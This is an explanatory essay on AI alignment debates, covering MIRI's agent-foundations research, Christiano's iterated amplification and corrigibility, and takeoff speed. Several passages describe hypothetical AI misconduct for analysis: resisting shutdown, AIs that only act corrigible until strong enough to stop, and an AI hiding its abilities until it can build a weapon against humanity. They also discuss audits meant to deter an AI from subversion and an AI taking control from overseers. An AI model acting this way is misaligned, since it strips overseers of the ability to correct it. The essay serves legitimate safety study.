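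Ngo later wrote that he had come to endorse something very close to the realism he once criticized, and that he would like people to treat even sociology and ethics more like physics.

### Attempts to locate the crux

Ben Cottier and Shah tried to diagram the disagreement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah was then a doctoral student, announced their diagram in August 2019. It uses arrows to connect the key and controversial hypotheses in AI safety, and leaves out premises that nearly everyone in the field accepted, such as the complexity of human values.

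The diagram places questions about intelligence next to questions about AI development. The comments on *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* discuss an arrow from AI unintentionally becoming an agent to a failure to give AI the intended target. Someone's view about one box can therefore change what they should think about several others. A weaker connection was left out to keep the diagram readable, which a reply in the comments explains as a matter of "clutter budget". Another comment points out that nearly everything in the diagram concerns the technical side of the problem.

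Issa Rice, who keeps the Issawiki pages, took up the narrower question of HRAD in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020). Rice described three possible "worlds", in each of which MIRI has a different reason for its research and critics have something different to reject. In the first, MIRI wants only to become less confused. In the second, it wants a theory precise enough to build an AI from the ground up. In the third, it wants a theory that can predict what any AI will do, including one somebody else has trained.

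Rice combined these into a single position. Someone who thinks HRAD is the overwhelming priority believes that safety work on machine learning is not promising, and also believes at least one of the following:

- Rough theory: even an imprecise theory of rationality would help align AI.
- Precise theory: researchers can find a precise theory, and it would help align AI.
- Prediction: researchers can find a precise theory that predicts the behavior of any agent.

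For a supporter of HRAD who accepts everything on the list, the only single belief that could be a crux is that machine learning safety is unpromising. They could give up any one of the three claims about theory and keep their conclusion, because the other two would still support it.

| What a supporter believes about theory | Single beliefs that would change their conclusion |
|---|---|
| All three claims | Only that machine learning safety is unpromising |
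| Rough theory only | That machine learning safety is unpromising; that a rough theory helps |
| Precise theory only | That machine learning safety is unpromising; that researchers can find a precise theory; that it would help |

A critic who rejects every item would not convert after changing their mind about only one. If they lost faith in machine learning safety, they would still see no use for the theory, and if they came to believe in the theory, they would still think machine learning safety was a good alternative. The critic therefore has no double crux with a supporter who accepts everything, even though the two disagree about every item.

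Rice thought MIRI mostly held the first or second view, and hoped its researchers would say which. Bensinger replied that these two sounded about right, and that during the critical period when very capable AI is new, nobody was likely to have a theory that predicts arbitrary agents. He added that he hadn't checked this with MIRI's researchers, who had different ideas about how things might go well. Wentworth, however, said he was mainly working towards a theory for analyzing arbitrary agents, and expected to be able to solve the problem directly.

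David Manheim, another researcher, objected to Rice's definition of precision. Rice had called a theory precise if people can build several layers on top of it. Manheim thought the real advantage of a precise theory is that its users can tell how wrong it becomes as they move away from the case it describes. For example, economists know that people aren't perfectly rational, but they can begin to estimate how much assuming perfect rationality distorts their results. They can't yet do this with more realistic psychology. Manheim and Rice later wrote *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022), which ranks HRAD among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

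### Whether the abstractions have earned trust

In their second debate in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how anyone could know that such a theory is true. Yudkowsky's expectation of catastrophe relies on two abstractions, consequentialism and expected utility. Consequentialism here means choosing actions by their outcomes. Expected utility is a formal account of choice in which an agent weights each outcome's value by its probability and compares the totals.

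Ngo asked what successful predictions expected utility theory had made. He said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that science's only reliable protection against this is to predict something new and then check. He argued that if the theory is as deep as Yudkowsky believes, it should have revealed something unexpected that people can already verify. He gave probability theory as an example of success, because the central limit theorem, which describes how sums of many random quantities behave, has so many applications.

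Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions are so familiar that people no longer notice them. For example, people want some things more than others, and they put more effort into plans that they expect to work. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they look for another. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex, something everyone already knew. But without evolution, organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. As for Ngo's example, he said that by the same standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed too easy to him.

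He did make one prediction about AI, which was that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to outcomes and to the possible paths towards them, and use both sets of weights to divide its resources among competing plans. He qualified this with "by default, usually, roughly".

Natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general optimization that anyone has seen. Yudkowsky also argued that a person who declines to theorize from them will still make predictions, but from theories they haven't stated. He claimed to adjust his confidence to the evidence. He would call a perpetual motion machine impossible, but about AI he said only that things looked bad and that people should watch for a "miracle". When Ngo asked whether the chance of being saved by a miracle was above or below 10%, Yudkowsky said below, largely because people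 seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

Soares suspected that they had found a "meta-crux", a disagreement about which conclusions an observation supports. If so, they could agree on every fact about intelligence and still differ in how confident they were of disaster.

Christiano had described the same disagreement with MIRI two years earlier. He told AI Impacts that MIRI often rejected a promising approach because it didn't reach "the real essence of the problem", and that he wanted to know how anyone had established what the essence was. He said that few candidate solutions had failed so far, and that in his experience researchers often make no progress on a problem at first and then solve it after ten years of work. He gave odds of about two to one that a non-trivial alignment problem exists, and at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve it completely on paper in advance,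 though he warned that all his numbers were very made up.

Shah summarized this interview in the Alignment Newsletter. In his reading, MIRI considers its arguments very strong, while Christiano finds them plausible but not very strong evidence, and this extra uncertainty makes him much more optimistic. Shah mostly agreed with Christiano, but was less comforted by the history of algorithm problems, because those problems have clean formal statements and nobody can yet state the alignment problem without using intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something".

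Christiano also said he would come close to MIRI's pessimism if he learned both that AI resembling current systems is insolubly hard to align and that nobody would ever be able to explain this to others better than MIRI already could. He included the second condition because people who can see clearly that an AI will destroy what they value may choose not to build it. He did not include the existence of a simple theory of intelligence among his conditions.

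### After the success of machine learning

The leading AI systems of 2026 came from large-scale training, not from a theory of intelligence. This supports an intuition Taylor attributed to Christiano, that machines get good rules of reasoning mostly by learning them. By Dewey's reasoning, it also counts against HRAD, since much of his remaining hope for HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the AI of 2017.

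But the success of training shows how people can build capable AI, and people can build things they don't understand. As one of Ngo's critics pointed out, people made cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. MIRI's argument was about whether anyone could have good grounds for calling an AI they don't understand safe.

Taylor wrote a second article after talking with Soares and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. In it, she distinguished an AI's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand, from its subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers don't understand by default. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo understood its search through possible moves and its training procedure, but they didn't understand in the same way how the trained networks judged a position. In large language models, much more of the reasoning happens in the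 part that designers don't understand. If MIRI was right about the danger of leaving confusion inside a subsystem, that danger now applies to more of an AI's reasoning.

The claim that intelligence has a simple theory does poorly on two of the four tests for a proposed crux. Demski rejected it as a description of his view, and both his reasons and Rice's logic suggest that someone could change their mind about it without changing their conclusion about MIRI's research. A better candidate is the belief that nobody can make machine-learned AI safe without such a theory. Dewey, Demski and Rice each arrived at something close to this belief, although they were reading and answering many of the same arguments. People also give it very different probabilities. Adam Gleave, another researcher AI Impacts interviewed, gave about a 10% chance that every design without a mathematical foundation is unsafe,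 a view he called a caricature of MIRI's.

This candidate crux can lead to different expectations about what is inside AI systems. Shah told AI Impacts that the AIs of the time looked like a grab bag of heuristics, and he doubted that more capable ones would divide naturally into a goal, a model of the world and a search for plans. Yudkowsky expected a capable network to contain something that weighs outcomes and paths. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks could in principle look for either.

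The two sides might still argue about what they had found. When Ngo asked about people who follow a rule, such as not killing, without thinking about its consequences, Yudkowsky replied that they still have a consequentialist structure but aren't aware of it. By that standard, a network full of heuristics could count as a consequentialist if its heuristics together steered it reliably towards some result. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what a network without that structure would look like, and Ngo and Yudkowsky didn't agree on this in their exchange.

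## Whether an amplified system stays as safe as its parts

If nobody can make machine-learned AI safe without a theory of intelligence, MIRI was right to look for one. Christiano thought it could be done without one, mainly because of iterated amplification. He and Yudkowsky argued in detail about whether each new AI the process produced would be as safe as the one before.

### The claim

Call the starting AI A₀, the team of a person and several copies of it Amplify(A₀), and the AI that learns from the team A₁. The next round does the same with A₁ and produces A₂. The argument that every AI in the series is safe works by induction, from three premises:

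1. A₀ is safe.
2. If an AI is safe, so is the team built from copies of it.
3. If the team is safe, so is the AI that learns from it.

Each AI must also be more capable than the one before it. "Safe" here means corrigible in Christiano's loose sense, so a safe AI may make mistakes but does not work against its overseers.

Yudkowsky said it was obviously false that any combination of safe parts is safe, and he expected Christiano to agree. Christiano never claimed otherwise. He replied that an AI becomes dangerous because of particular pressures in its training or design. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat.

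### One round of amplification

In *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), Alex Zhu gave an example of a team going wrong while it tries to increase YouTube's revenue. With some invented details added, the round might go like this:

1. The company asks a person, H, how to raise revenue. H asks one copy of the AI what revenue depends on, and it answers that more views bring in more money.
2. H asks a second copy to suggest changes to the site that would attract views, and a third to estimate how many views each change would bring.
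3. H compares the estimates and recommends a change. This is the amplification step, and the team has answered a question that was too large for any one copy.
4. In the distillation step, trainers teach a new AI to answer such questions directly. They reward it when the team approves of its answers and its reasons.
5. In the next round, H works with copies of the new AI and can give them harder questions.

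Now suppose the third copy counts every view three times. Its job was to find high numbers of views, and it doesn't know that H wanted them as a guide to revenue. Every copy is trying to help, but H recommends the wrong change, and the new AI learns from that recommendation.

### Zhu's restatement

Zhu had been very confused about Christiano's plan and repeatedly asked him to clarify it. Zhu wrote the FAQ to clear up common misunderstandings, not as an airtight defense.

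In Zhu's account, imitating the previous team mainly gets each new AI started. One misunderstanding was that the new AI only imitates. Most of the assurance of safety comes from the team questioning the new AI about its reasoning, rewarding what it approves of and punishing anything subversive. The team should be able to do this because the new AI, though stronger than one copy of the old AI, is much weaker than the whole team.

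The plan, as Zhu described it, depends on four main assumptions:

- Simplicity: corrigibility has a simple core that people can easily give to a powerful AI.
- Robustness: an AI that is somewhat corrigible will want to become more so.
- Oversight: the team can recognize any subversive plan the new AI makes.
- Universality: a fairly simple assistant can work out arbitrarily complex things in small steps if it has enough time.

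Zhu also reported that Christiano considered the plan far from complete. Nobody knew how to guarantee that an AI would never fail catastrophically, how to extract useful information about a network's reasoning, or how to define corrigibility formally.

Yudkowsky answered in a long comment. He didn't want to put much effort into arguing until he knew whether Christiano endorsed the FAQ, but he tentatively described two disagreements. One was whether ordinary training, given far more computing power, can teach something as complex as corrigibility without also introducing unintended motives. The other was whether corrigibility is natural for an AI to learn. He accepted that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole, but he doubted that an AI would learn that core from training on examples labeled by people.

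### Errors in imitation

A few months earlier, in March 2018, Yudkowsky had written a longer critique, to which Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea of exact imitation. Suppose trainers reward a program for solving a Rubik's cube. They can easily check that it solves the cube, but much less easily that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid it, because the imitation would have only the person's properties.

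However, he thought imitating someone exactly was harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a Go program that beats the historical master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's. So an AI that could imitate people exactly would already be dangerously powerful.

Inexact imitation might be easier, but its safety would depend on what errors it made. Yudkowsky would mostly trust an imitation whose only difference from Christiano was an IQ five points lower. He would not trust one that had only convinced a human judge it was human, because it could have any fault the judge couldn't detect.

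Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He hoped to use two safeguards instead. The team would examine the new AI's actions with some access to its internal workings, and trainers would look for situations where it was especially likely to do something terrible. The imitations could then "mess up all over the place", as long as the mistakes made them less competent and not dangerous. He thought both safeguards were hard to build, and told Yudkowsky that if either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

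The team can't examine everything, so Zhu's version relies on random audits with severe punishments. He compared the new AI to a taxpayer who is 99% sure of getting away with evasion but is too frightened of the penalty to try. In the simplest calculation, a 1% chance of being caught deters someone only if the penalty is more than 99 times the gain. If the auditors miss half of the violations in what they examine, the penalty must be more than 199 times the gain. The calculation also assumes that the overseers can still punish the AI afterwards, which may not be true if it plans to take control from them.

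Small risks can add up over many rounds. If each round had an independent 1% chance of making the system unsafe, and nothing repaired the damage, the system would have about a 37% chance of still being safe after 100 rounds. One commenter on the FAQ pointed out that the induction therefore needs an extra guarantee. A corrigible team that performs well on average may still miss an obscure kind of incorrigibility that training has introduced, so the team must be able to detect every such fault in its successor, and the successor must inherit that ability.

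Training may also favor bad behavior. Yudkowsky argued that any process powerful enough to reproduce humanlike thinking from labeled examples is too powerful to be assumed neutral. Generative adversarial networks train two networks against each other and are often unstable. He said they would have worked on the first try if training were as well behaved as Christiano needed. Christiano replied that they had, since their inventor reportedly got them running the night he thought of them. He expected alignment to need a lot of tinkering too, but found that acceptable as long as people could do it while AI was scaling up and the amount didn't grow with the cost of the project.

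He was more concerned that an AI might mistakenly dismantle the system for correcting its mistakes. If an AI performs badly in new conditions, its trainers can retrain it on those conditions, but they may be unable to do so once that system is gone.

### Short exchanges and understanding

Even perfectly safe copies might not be able to make the team safe. When Yudkowsky asked what a large team would look like, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who speaks no Chinese but produces good Chinese replies by following written rules. The person in Searle's room can't use the replies to order the food they like, because they don't know what they are writing. Yudkowsky argued that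 good people inside a bureaucracy similarly can't direct it towards good ends if only the bureaucracy as a whole understands what it is doing.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. He imagined copies of an agent that starts out knowing only arithmetic and lives for one day, long enough to learn algebra. He didn't see how these agents could invent the method unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program. In that case, the program's goals would matter rather than the agents'.

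Christiano thought he and MIRI disagreed about whether people can break intellectual work into small parts, and he wanted to settle the question by experiment. He admitted that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he expected people to converge on good enough answers even if each had little time.

Zhu defended this intuition with a calculation about Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that each 20-point drop in IQ, from 180 down to 120, multiplies the time needed by 100. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion.

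The calculation assumes that extra time can always make up for less ability. If people below some level could never have one of the necessary ideas, no number of years would be enough. Christiano believes there is such a threshold, but he puts chimpanzees below it and most people above it. Yudkowsky's version also divides the two billion years among about 730 billion people who have one day each, and whatever one of them learns is lost unless the next can absorb it from a message.

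By the time Zhu wrote, Christiano had changed HCH, the idealized tree of people consulting copies of themselves, in a way that helps with this. In the original version, now called weak HCH, a person could only ask questions and get answers. In strong HCH, the copies can talk to each other directly and use a shared memory, so people who don't know calculus could gradually build up the knowledge to design a rocket. But Zhu compared these people to ants in a colony, each doing a small part of a larger mind's work. This is very close to Yudkowsky's worry, because the larger mind may know things that none of the people do. The change makes it easier to believe that the team could be capable, but harder to see why it would be safe.

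Some tasks may be impossible to break into parts. Zhu thought Go was easy to divide, since the team can search through possible moves, but that translation was much harder, because translators can't explain most of what they know. Christiano had discussed such cases with Wei Dai, and answered that the team would at some point have to rely on a statistical pattern, that one thing usually leads to another, without being able to explain it further. The team would then be using knowledge that none of its members could check by reasoning.

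### Whether corrigibility corrects itself

Zhu asked what would happen if one helper delegated to another, and so on through 100 layers. The last helper would probably have a very distorted idea of what the user wanted. Christiano answered that the helpers have to pass on corrigibility, rather than an accurate account of the user's values. Corrigibility includes extreme caution about whether they are helping and a habit of asking when they aren't sure.

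Christiano (in his essay on corrigibility) and Zhu thought this kind of corrigibility might have a broad basin, meaning that an AI that starts out roughly corrigible tends to become more so. An AI that worries about making mistakes will want to get better at noticing them, which should make it more careful.

In a simple model, every round adds one unit of error and multiplies the existing error by a number r. If r is 0.8, so that each AI corrects a fifth of the error it inherits, the total levels off at five units. After 100 rounds, the total is 100 if r is 1, meaning nothing is corrected, and about 138,000 if r is 1.1. People who believe in a basin expect r to be below 1, while others have reason to worry that error will keep growing in later rounds.

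Yudkowsky expected the errors to grow. He argued that almost any detailed way of thinking leads an agent away from deference as it becomes more intelligent. In his example, people are taught from childhood to respect and obey aliens that eat babies. As these people grow wiser and think through the consequences of their own values, they find less reason to obey. He also compared training to natural selection, which favored people who left more descendants but gave them many other desires. He had trouble imagining Christiano's scheme working on "the first, second, or tenth try" in its first six months.

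Another participant suspected that there was a broad basin of AIs that act corrigible until they are strong enough to stop, but no such basin of truly corrigible AIs. Both kinds would give the same answers while weak, so a team that examined only an AI's behavior and stated reasons might push it into the basin of AIs that only act corrigible.

Christiano held that the gap between the smartest aligned AI people had and the one they were training would always be small, so nobody would have to make an extremely powerful AI safe in a single step. Buck Shlegeris, his co-author on the OpenAI experiments, guessed that Yudkowsky would agree that a safe AI with an IQ of 199 would help people build one with an IQ of 200, but would object that even the first, unintelligent AI in the series would have to come from a very powerful learning process, which could already produce dangerous goals. A basin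 doesn't resolve this objection to the first premise of the induction, because no AI would be inside the basin to begin with.

In a comment on *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), Christiano also conceded that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely and that no known training method could be trusted to produce it. According to Zhu, he would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility turned out not to be robust or if AI couldn't learn it safely.

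### Whether Zhu had found the crux

Zhu added a note saying that Christiano has no major disagreements with the restatement, although he had asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts. One reader later said the restatement was a major factor in their decision to work on Christiano's agenda.

Zhu's FAQ is an unusually reliable account of Christiano's view, but it doesn't cover Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky derived the two disagreements from the FAQ in his comment, and Christiano thought part of that comment responded to a misreading. Yudkowsky had acknowledged the risk of misreading Christiano in March, when he said he couldn't claim to pass an Ideological Turing Test for Christiano's position.

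Swapping beliefs has very different effects on the two men. Christiano's plan needs every premise, so he would lose much of his confidence in it if he gave up on oversight or corrigibility. Yudkowsky said that he would start to take a practical interest in amplification, as he understood it, if he believed all of the following:

- People can build AI strong enough to learn these imitations before some other AI destroys the world.
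- The imitations stay good even though they are imperfect, and so do imitations of whole teams of imitations.
- A team of them could carry out a pivotal act, meaning one large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI, and the goodness of its members would govern what it did.
- People can get a powerful AI, or a collection of mostly untrustworthy ones, to imitate faithfully without too many human examples or too much extra computing.

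Each of the main premises is a crux for Christiano's confidence in his plan, but none is a double crux, because accepting any one of them would not have been enough to change Yudkowsky's mind. For example, if Yudkowsky had become convinced that corrigibility has a broad basin, he could still have thought that the bureaucracy would understand things its members didn't.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on how much slower an aligned system could be than its competitors. Yudkowsky thought it might be able to run 20 times slower but not a million times slower, while Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly fatal. They also discussed an early idea of Christiano's for training a million varied predictors and discarding those that disagreed with real people. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each a day of someone's thought, or about 38,000 years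 in total. Christiano believed mathematicians could greatly reduce the number, but he had already become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons.

At the end of the exchange, Christiano said that the difficulties were real and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but he suspected that they disagreed about the alternatives. He thought MIRI's research would face most of the same problems later, so working on decision theory first was a way of "procrastinating on the key difficulties". Yudkowsky thought that amplification, as it stood, wouldn't produce a safe and powerful AI unless people already had one, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. The disagreement thus returns to the belief that Dewey, Demski and Rice had identified, about how promising it is to work on machine learning directly.

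Other people later identified some of the same points as Zhu. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and a co-writer paraphrased the similar dispute between Yudkowsky and researchers such as Ngo and Shah, and suggested that one crux might be how simple corrigibility is. They knew the earlier debates, so this is only weak confirmation. A participant in another discussion also noticed that the two sides mean different things by "corrigibility".

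### What became of amplification

Christiano's emphasis was already changing in 2018. He told Yudkowsky that he had become more optimistic about verification and making networks transparent, and Zhu reported that Christiano was concentrating on getting understandable descriptions of an AI's reasoning. ARC's first report, in December 2021, was about a similar problem, how to elicit the knowledge contained in a trained model.

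By June 2022, Christiano had also moved towards Yudkowsky on how hard the problem might be. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agreed that researchers in other fields often choose problems they have a good chance of solving, while people chose alignment because it is important, though nobody has made sure it can be solved. He still rejected the comparison with natural selection and thought animal breeding was closer, because breeders choose the traits they want. He then repeated the basin argument with breeders in place of the team. He expected that people bred to be friendly and corrigible would turn out that way, at least up to current human ability. If the friendliest and smartest of them carefully ran the breeding program in every generation, he thought it might not break down until far beyond that level.

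MIRI also still holds its position. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, published in connection with its 2025 book on AI risk, it repeats that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. One critic of the book complained that MIRI had never answered the breeding argument. Another pointed to tests in which a model stopped resisting shutdown when researchers told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing its task. Those tests show that instructions can produce deference in a current model, but not whether the deference would survive if that model helped to train a stronger one.

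Imitating people has turned out to be much easier than Yudkowsky expected. In 2018 he called it "a pretty huge ask" to imitate people well enough to preserve their intelligence and goodness. A commenter later argued that progress in language models had made this view look much worse. That progress weakens his claim that only an extremely powerful AI could produce humanlike behavior. It doesn't affect his other claim, that an imitation can convince a judge and still hide faults, because a model's fluency is evidence only about the qualities a judge can see.

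*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts correction, without making the AI perform worse. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could block changes to its goals at no cost. If it chooses actions by those predictions, it has no reason to spend effort blocking the changes. The method bears on whether a goal can be both corrigible and competitive, which Yudkowsky doubted. But the paper doesn't show that a team of such AIs would be corrigible, or that an AI trained on the team's answers would be.

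The OpenAI experiments of 2018 measured whether small networks learned to solve puzzles. Those networks had no overseer to deceive and no opportunity to take control of anything, so the experiments don't test the original claim. To test it, researchers would have to measure how safe some AIs were individually, combine them into a team, train a new AI on the team's work and measure how safe that AI was. They would have to repeat this for enough rounds to see whether the faults were growing or shrinking. They would also need a way to find faults the team had missed, for example by planting some in advance and checking which survived.

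## How suddenly AI becomes powerful

Christiano's plan relies on people finding and fixing faults while AI is still improving, so it works only if AI becomes powerful slowly enough for the fixes to help. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much time people will have.

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist who expected AI to change the world over decades, as industry had. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano took up the gradualist side in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in September 2021. Scott Alexander combined their posts and chat logs into a single debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

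### The four-year doubling

Christiano states his view as a prediction about world output, the total value of what the world produces. He expects output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output now doubles about every 25 years.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
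| 25 years (now) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes several years in which the world economy grows nearly seven times as fast as it does today. He gives a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%.

Yudkowsky denies the claim. He thinks there are many separate reasons why no four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as one. Christiano had described the fast scenario as growth that jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said even this missed his view. He expects growth to stay at about 5% until everyone suddenly dies, so nobody would see 3,000%.

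Alexander explains why takeoff speed affects what people should work on. In a slow takeoff, people will see the danger coming and can test AIs slightly below human level, but many companies and governments will shape the outcome, so it makes sense to prepare institutions. In a fast takeoff, researchers must work out alignment theory beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such AI controls what happens. He ends with commenter Raemon's warning that a slow takeoff isn't necessarily safer, because partial changes would keep upsetting everyone's plans and fairly stupid AI systems could kill people before any superintelligence exists.

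The two men also disagree about how much of the danger comes from speed. Christiano told Yudkowsky that the risk from misaligned AI is almost independent of takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff makes early preparation more valuable. Yudkowsky said much of the threat comes from AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". Sudden takeoff therefore looks more like a crux for Yudkowsky's expectation of catastrophe, while for Christiano it mainly affects which research to do now.

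### Regulation and concealment

Alexander divides Yudkowsky's reasons into two contingent disagreements and two fundamental ones. The contingent ones could make world output a bad measure of AI even if the technology improved smoothly.

Christiano expects AI to drive cars well before it is superintelligent, and driverless cars to raise economic output. Yudkowsky replies that regulators may not approve the cars until after AI becomes dangerous, and that a dangerous AI doesn't need anyone's approval. He made the same point about vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day, and testing and approval take up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save little time.

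Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that, in a world with open borders and no laws restricting housing and medicine, output would double before human-level AI arrived, though perhaps not in four years. So part of his disagreement with Christiano was about governments. If they turned out to be more permissive than he expected, he could accept a period of fast growth without changing his mind about how intelligence works.

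The other contingent reason is that an AI may hide what it can do. In Alexander's example, an AI with an IQ of 200 doubles its IQ every six months and needs 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. If people would switch it off once they knew what it could do, its best plan is to appear less capable for the year it takes to reach 800. Output would grow more slowly than the AI's real ability, and then the AI would act. Yudkowsky added that an AI has a reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it does, and a reason to strike once it can hide everything. Its behavior would therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide grew smoothly.

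### Thresholds

The first fundamental disagreement is about whether smooth technical progress produces smooth effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although nobody can measure it well. Someone publishes a minor benchmark paper in the year it rises from 5 to 15, but the AI transforms society in the year it rises from 66 to 200.

Readers of the debate argued this point using real data. Matthew Barnett observed that the GPT language models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could have used that trend to predict when a model would become useful, because a small improvement in the score separated a largely useless model from one that people wanted to use. Yudkowsky compared relying on such trends to a shell game, in which someone points to a smooth line and then asks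 you to expect smoothness in something else. Christiano replied that he would happily make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any other effect, and that Yudkowsky should propose a different measure if he disliked these.

Christiano's challenge was fair, because a theory of sudden change that rules out nothing in advance can't be proven wrong. But as Gwern's objection shows, safety depends on which score makes an AI dangerous, and we can use the smooth trend lines to predict only how fast a score will rise.

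The two men also interpreted past inventions differently. Yudkowsky pointed to the Wright brothers, whose aircraft was not a larger copy of one that nearly flew, and to Bitcoin, which had no predecessor with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano distinguished innovations from industries, since he thought new inventions usually start with small effects, and that by the time they matter to the world, many people are improving them predictably. He put the atomic bomb at the outer limit of what was plausible for AI, and noted that it came from a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

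They examined one AI case in detail, the board game Go. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By DeepMind's figures, its program AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano adjusted for extra computing power and a flaw in the ratings, and settled on about ten years. He accepted that this was a big jump but attributed it to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. He expected fewer such jumps once AI attracted large investments.

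Yudkowsky thought that even well-funded fields leave important discoveries unmade. He accused Christiano of assuming, in his essay, a world without what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, which are discoverable facts that hardly anyone knows. In such a world, all the major companies would know the path to powerful AI and would be spending money on it. Christiano replied that secrets exist but are rare, especially where many people compete. Bensinger added that even in a perfectly efficient market, an undiscovered fact of physics can still surprise investors.

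### Chimpanzees and humans

Human evolution is Yudkowsky's main example of a threshold. According to Alexander, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, and so did the step from chimpanzees to humans. The first step made little difference to the world, but after the second, humans built spaceships and nuclear bombs.

Alexander converts the evolution from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans into AI's timescale, though he calls the comparison forced. That evolution took about seven million years, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. AI research was about 67 years old when he wrote, and 1.4% of 67 years is 11 months. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so at that pace the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

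Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in their circumstances, not for technology or science, so a simple change that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. AI companies are selecting for usefulness, so they would make such a change as soon as they found it. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

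Yudkowsky partly conceded this, and said the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are deliberately trying to build general intelligence. But he still held that a small change in design can bring ability in a great many areas at once. Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an animal adapted to a chimpanzee's life, and the result could eventually build nuclear power plants. He thought AI researchers might come across a similar change.

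Christiano's reply explains why evolution could leave an easy improvement unused, but it doesn't show that useful designs exist at every stage between a chimpanzee's intelligence and a person's. Competing companies will build and sell such designs one after another if they exist, but no amount of spending will produce them otherwise. Shah thought this question might be close to a crux for him. He had the impression that Yudkowsky considers general intelligence different in kind from what neural networks do, and Shah was "pretty unconvinced". Alexander concluded that the evolutionary example shouldn't count for much, which seems right, since a single case can show that a jump is possible but not how likely it is.

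### Self-improvement

The other fundamental disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs even better AI. Yudkowsky argued that past rates of progress depended on the speed of human thought. A mind running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he saw no reason it should still take 18 months to develop the next generation of computer chips.

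Christiano agrees that this feedback will eventually cause runaway growth. But he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, so research should speed up gradually. Yudkowsky replied that "before" could mean five days rather than five years, and that feedback loops don't respond smoothly to small changes. His example was a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, a population of 1,000 shrinks to about 368 after 1,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, it grows to about 2,717. After 10,000 generations, the first population has practically vanished and the second is about 22 million.

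Alexander found the comparison confusing because discoveries don't decay the way neutrons do. He reasoned that any AI that can keep improving itself will eventually become powerful, so the important question is how long each improvement takes. He proposed thinking of AI research as work that people and AI share, with people doing less of it over time.

In that picture, if AI does its share almost instantly, research goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, a hundred times at 99%, and a thousand times at 99.9%. Speed rises continuously, but the last few percentage points add far more than the first fifty. The result is Christiano's takeoff if AI takes a decade to go from half the work to 99.9%, and something close to Yudkowsky's if it takes a month.

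Yudkowsky could object that no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. Alexander doubted this, since interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need the professor for the hardest problems. He thought Yudkowsky had to assume a specific pattern, in which AI helps a little, then improves a lot without becoming more helpful, and then becomes superintelligent. Alexander saw no evidence for such a specific prediction.

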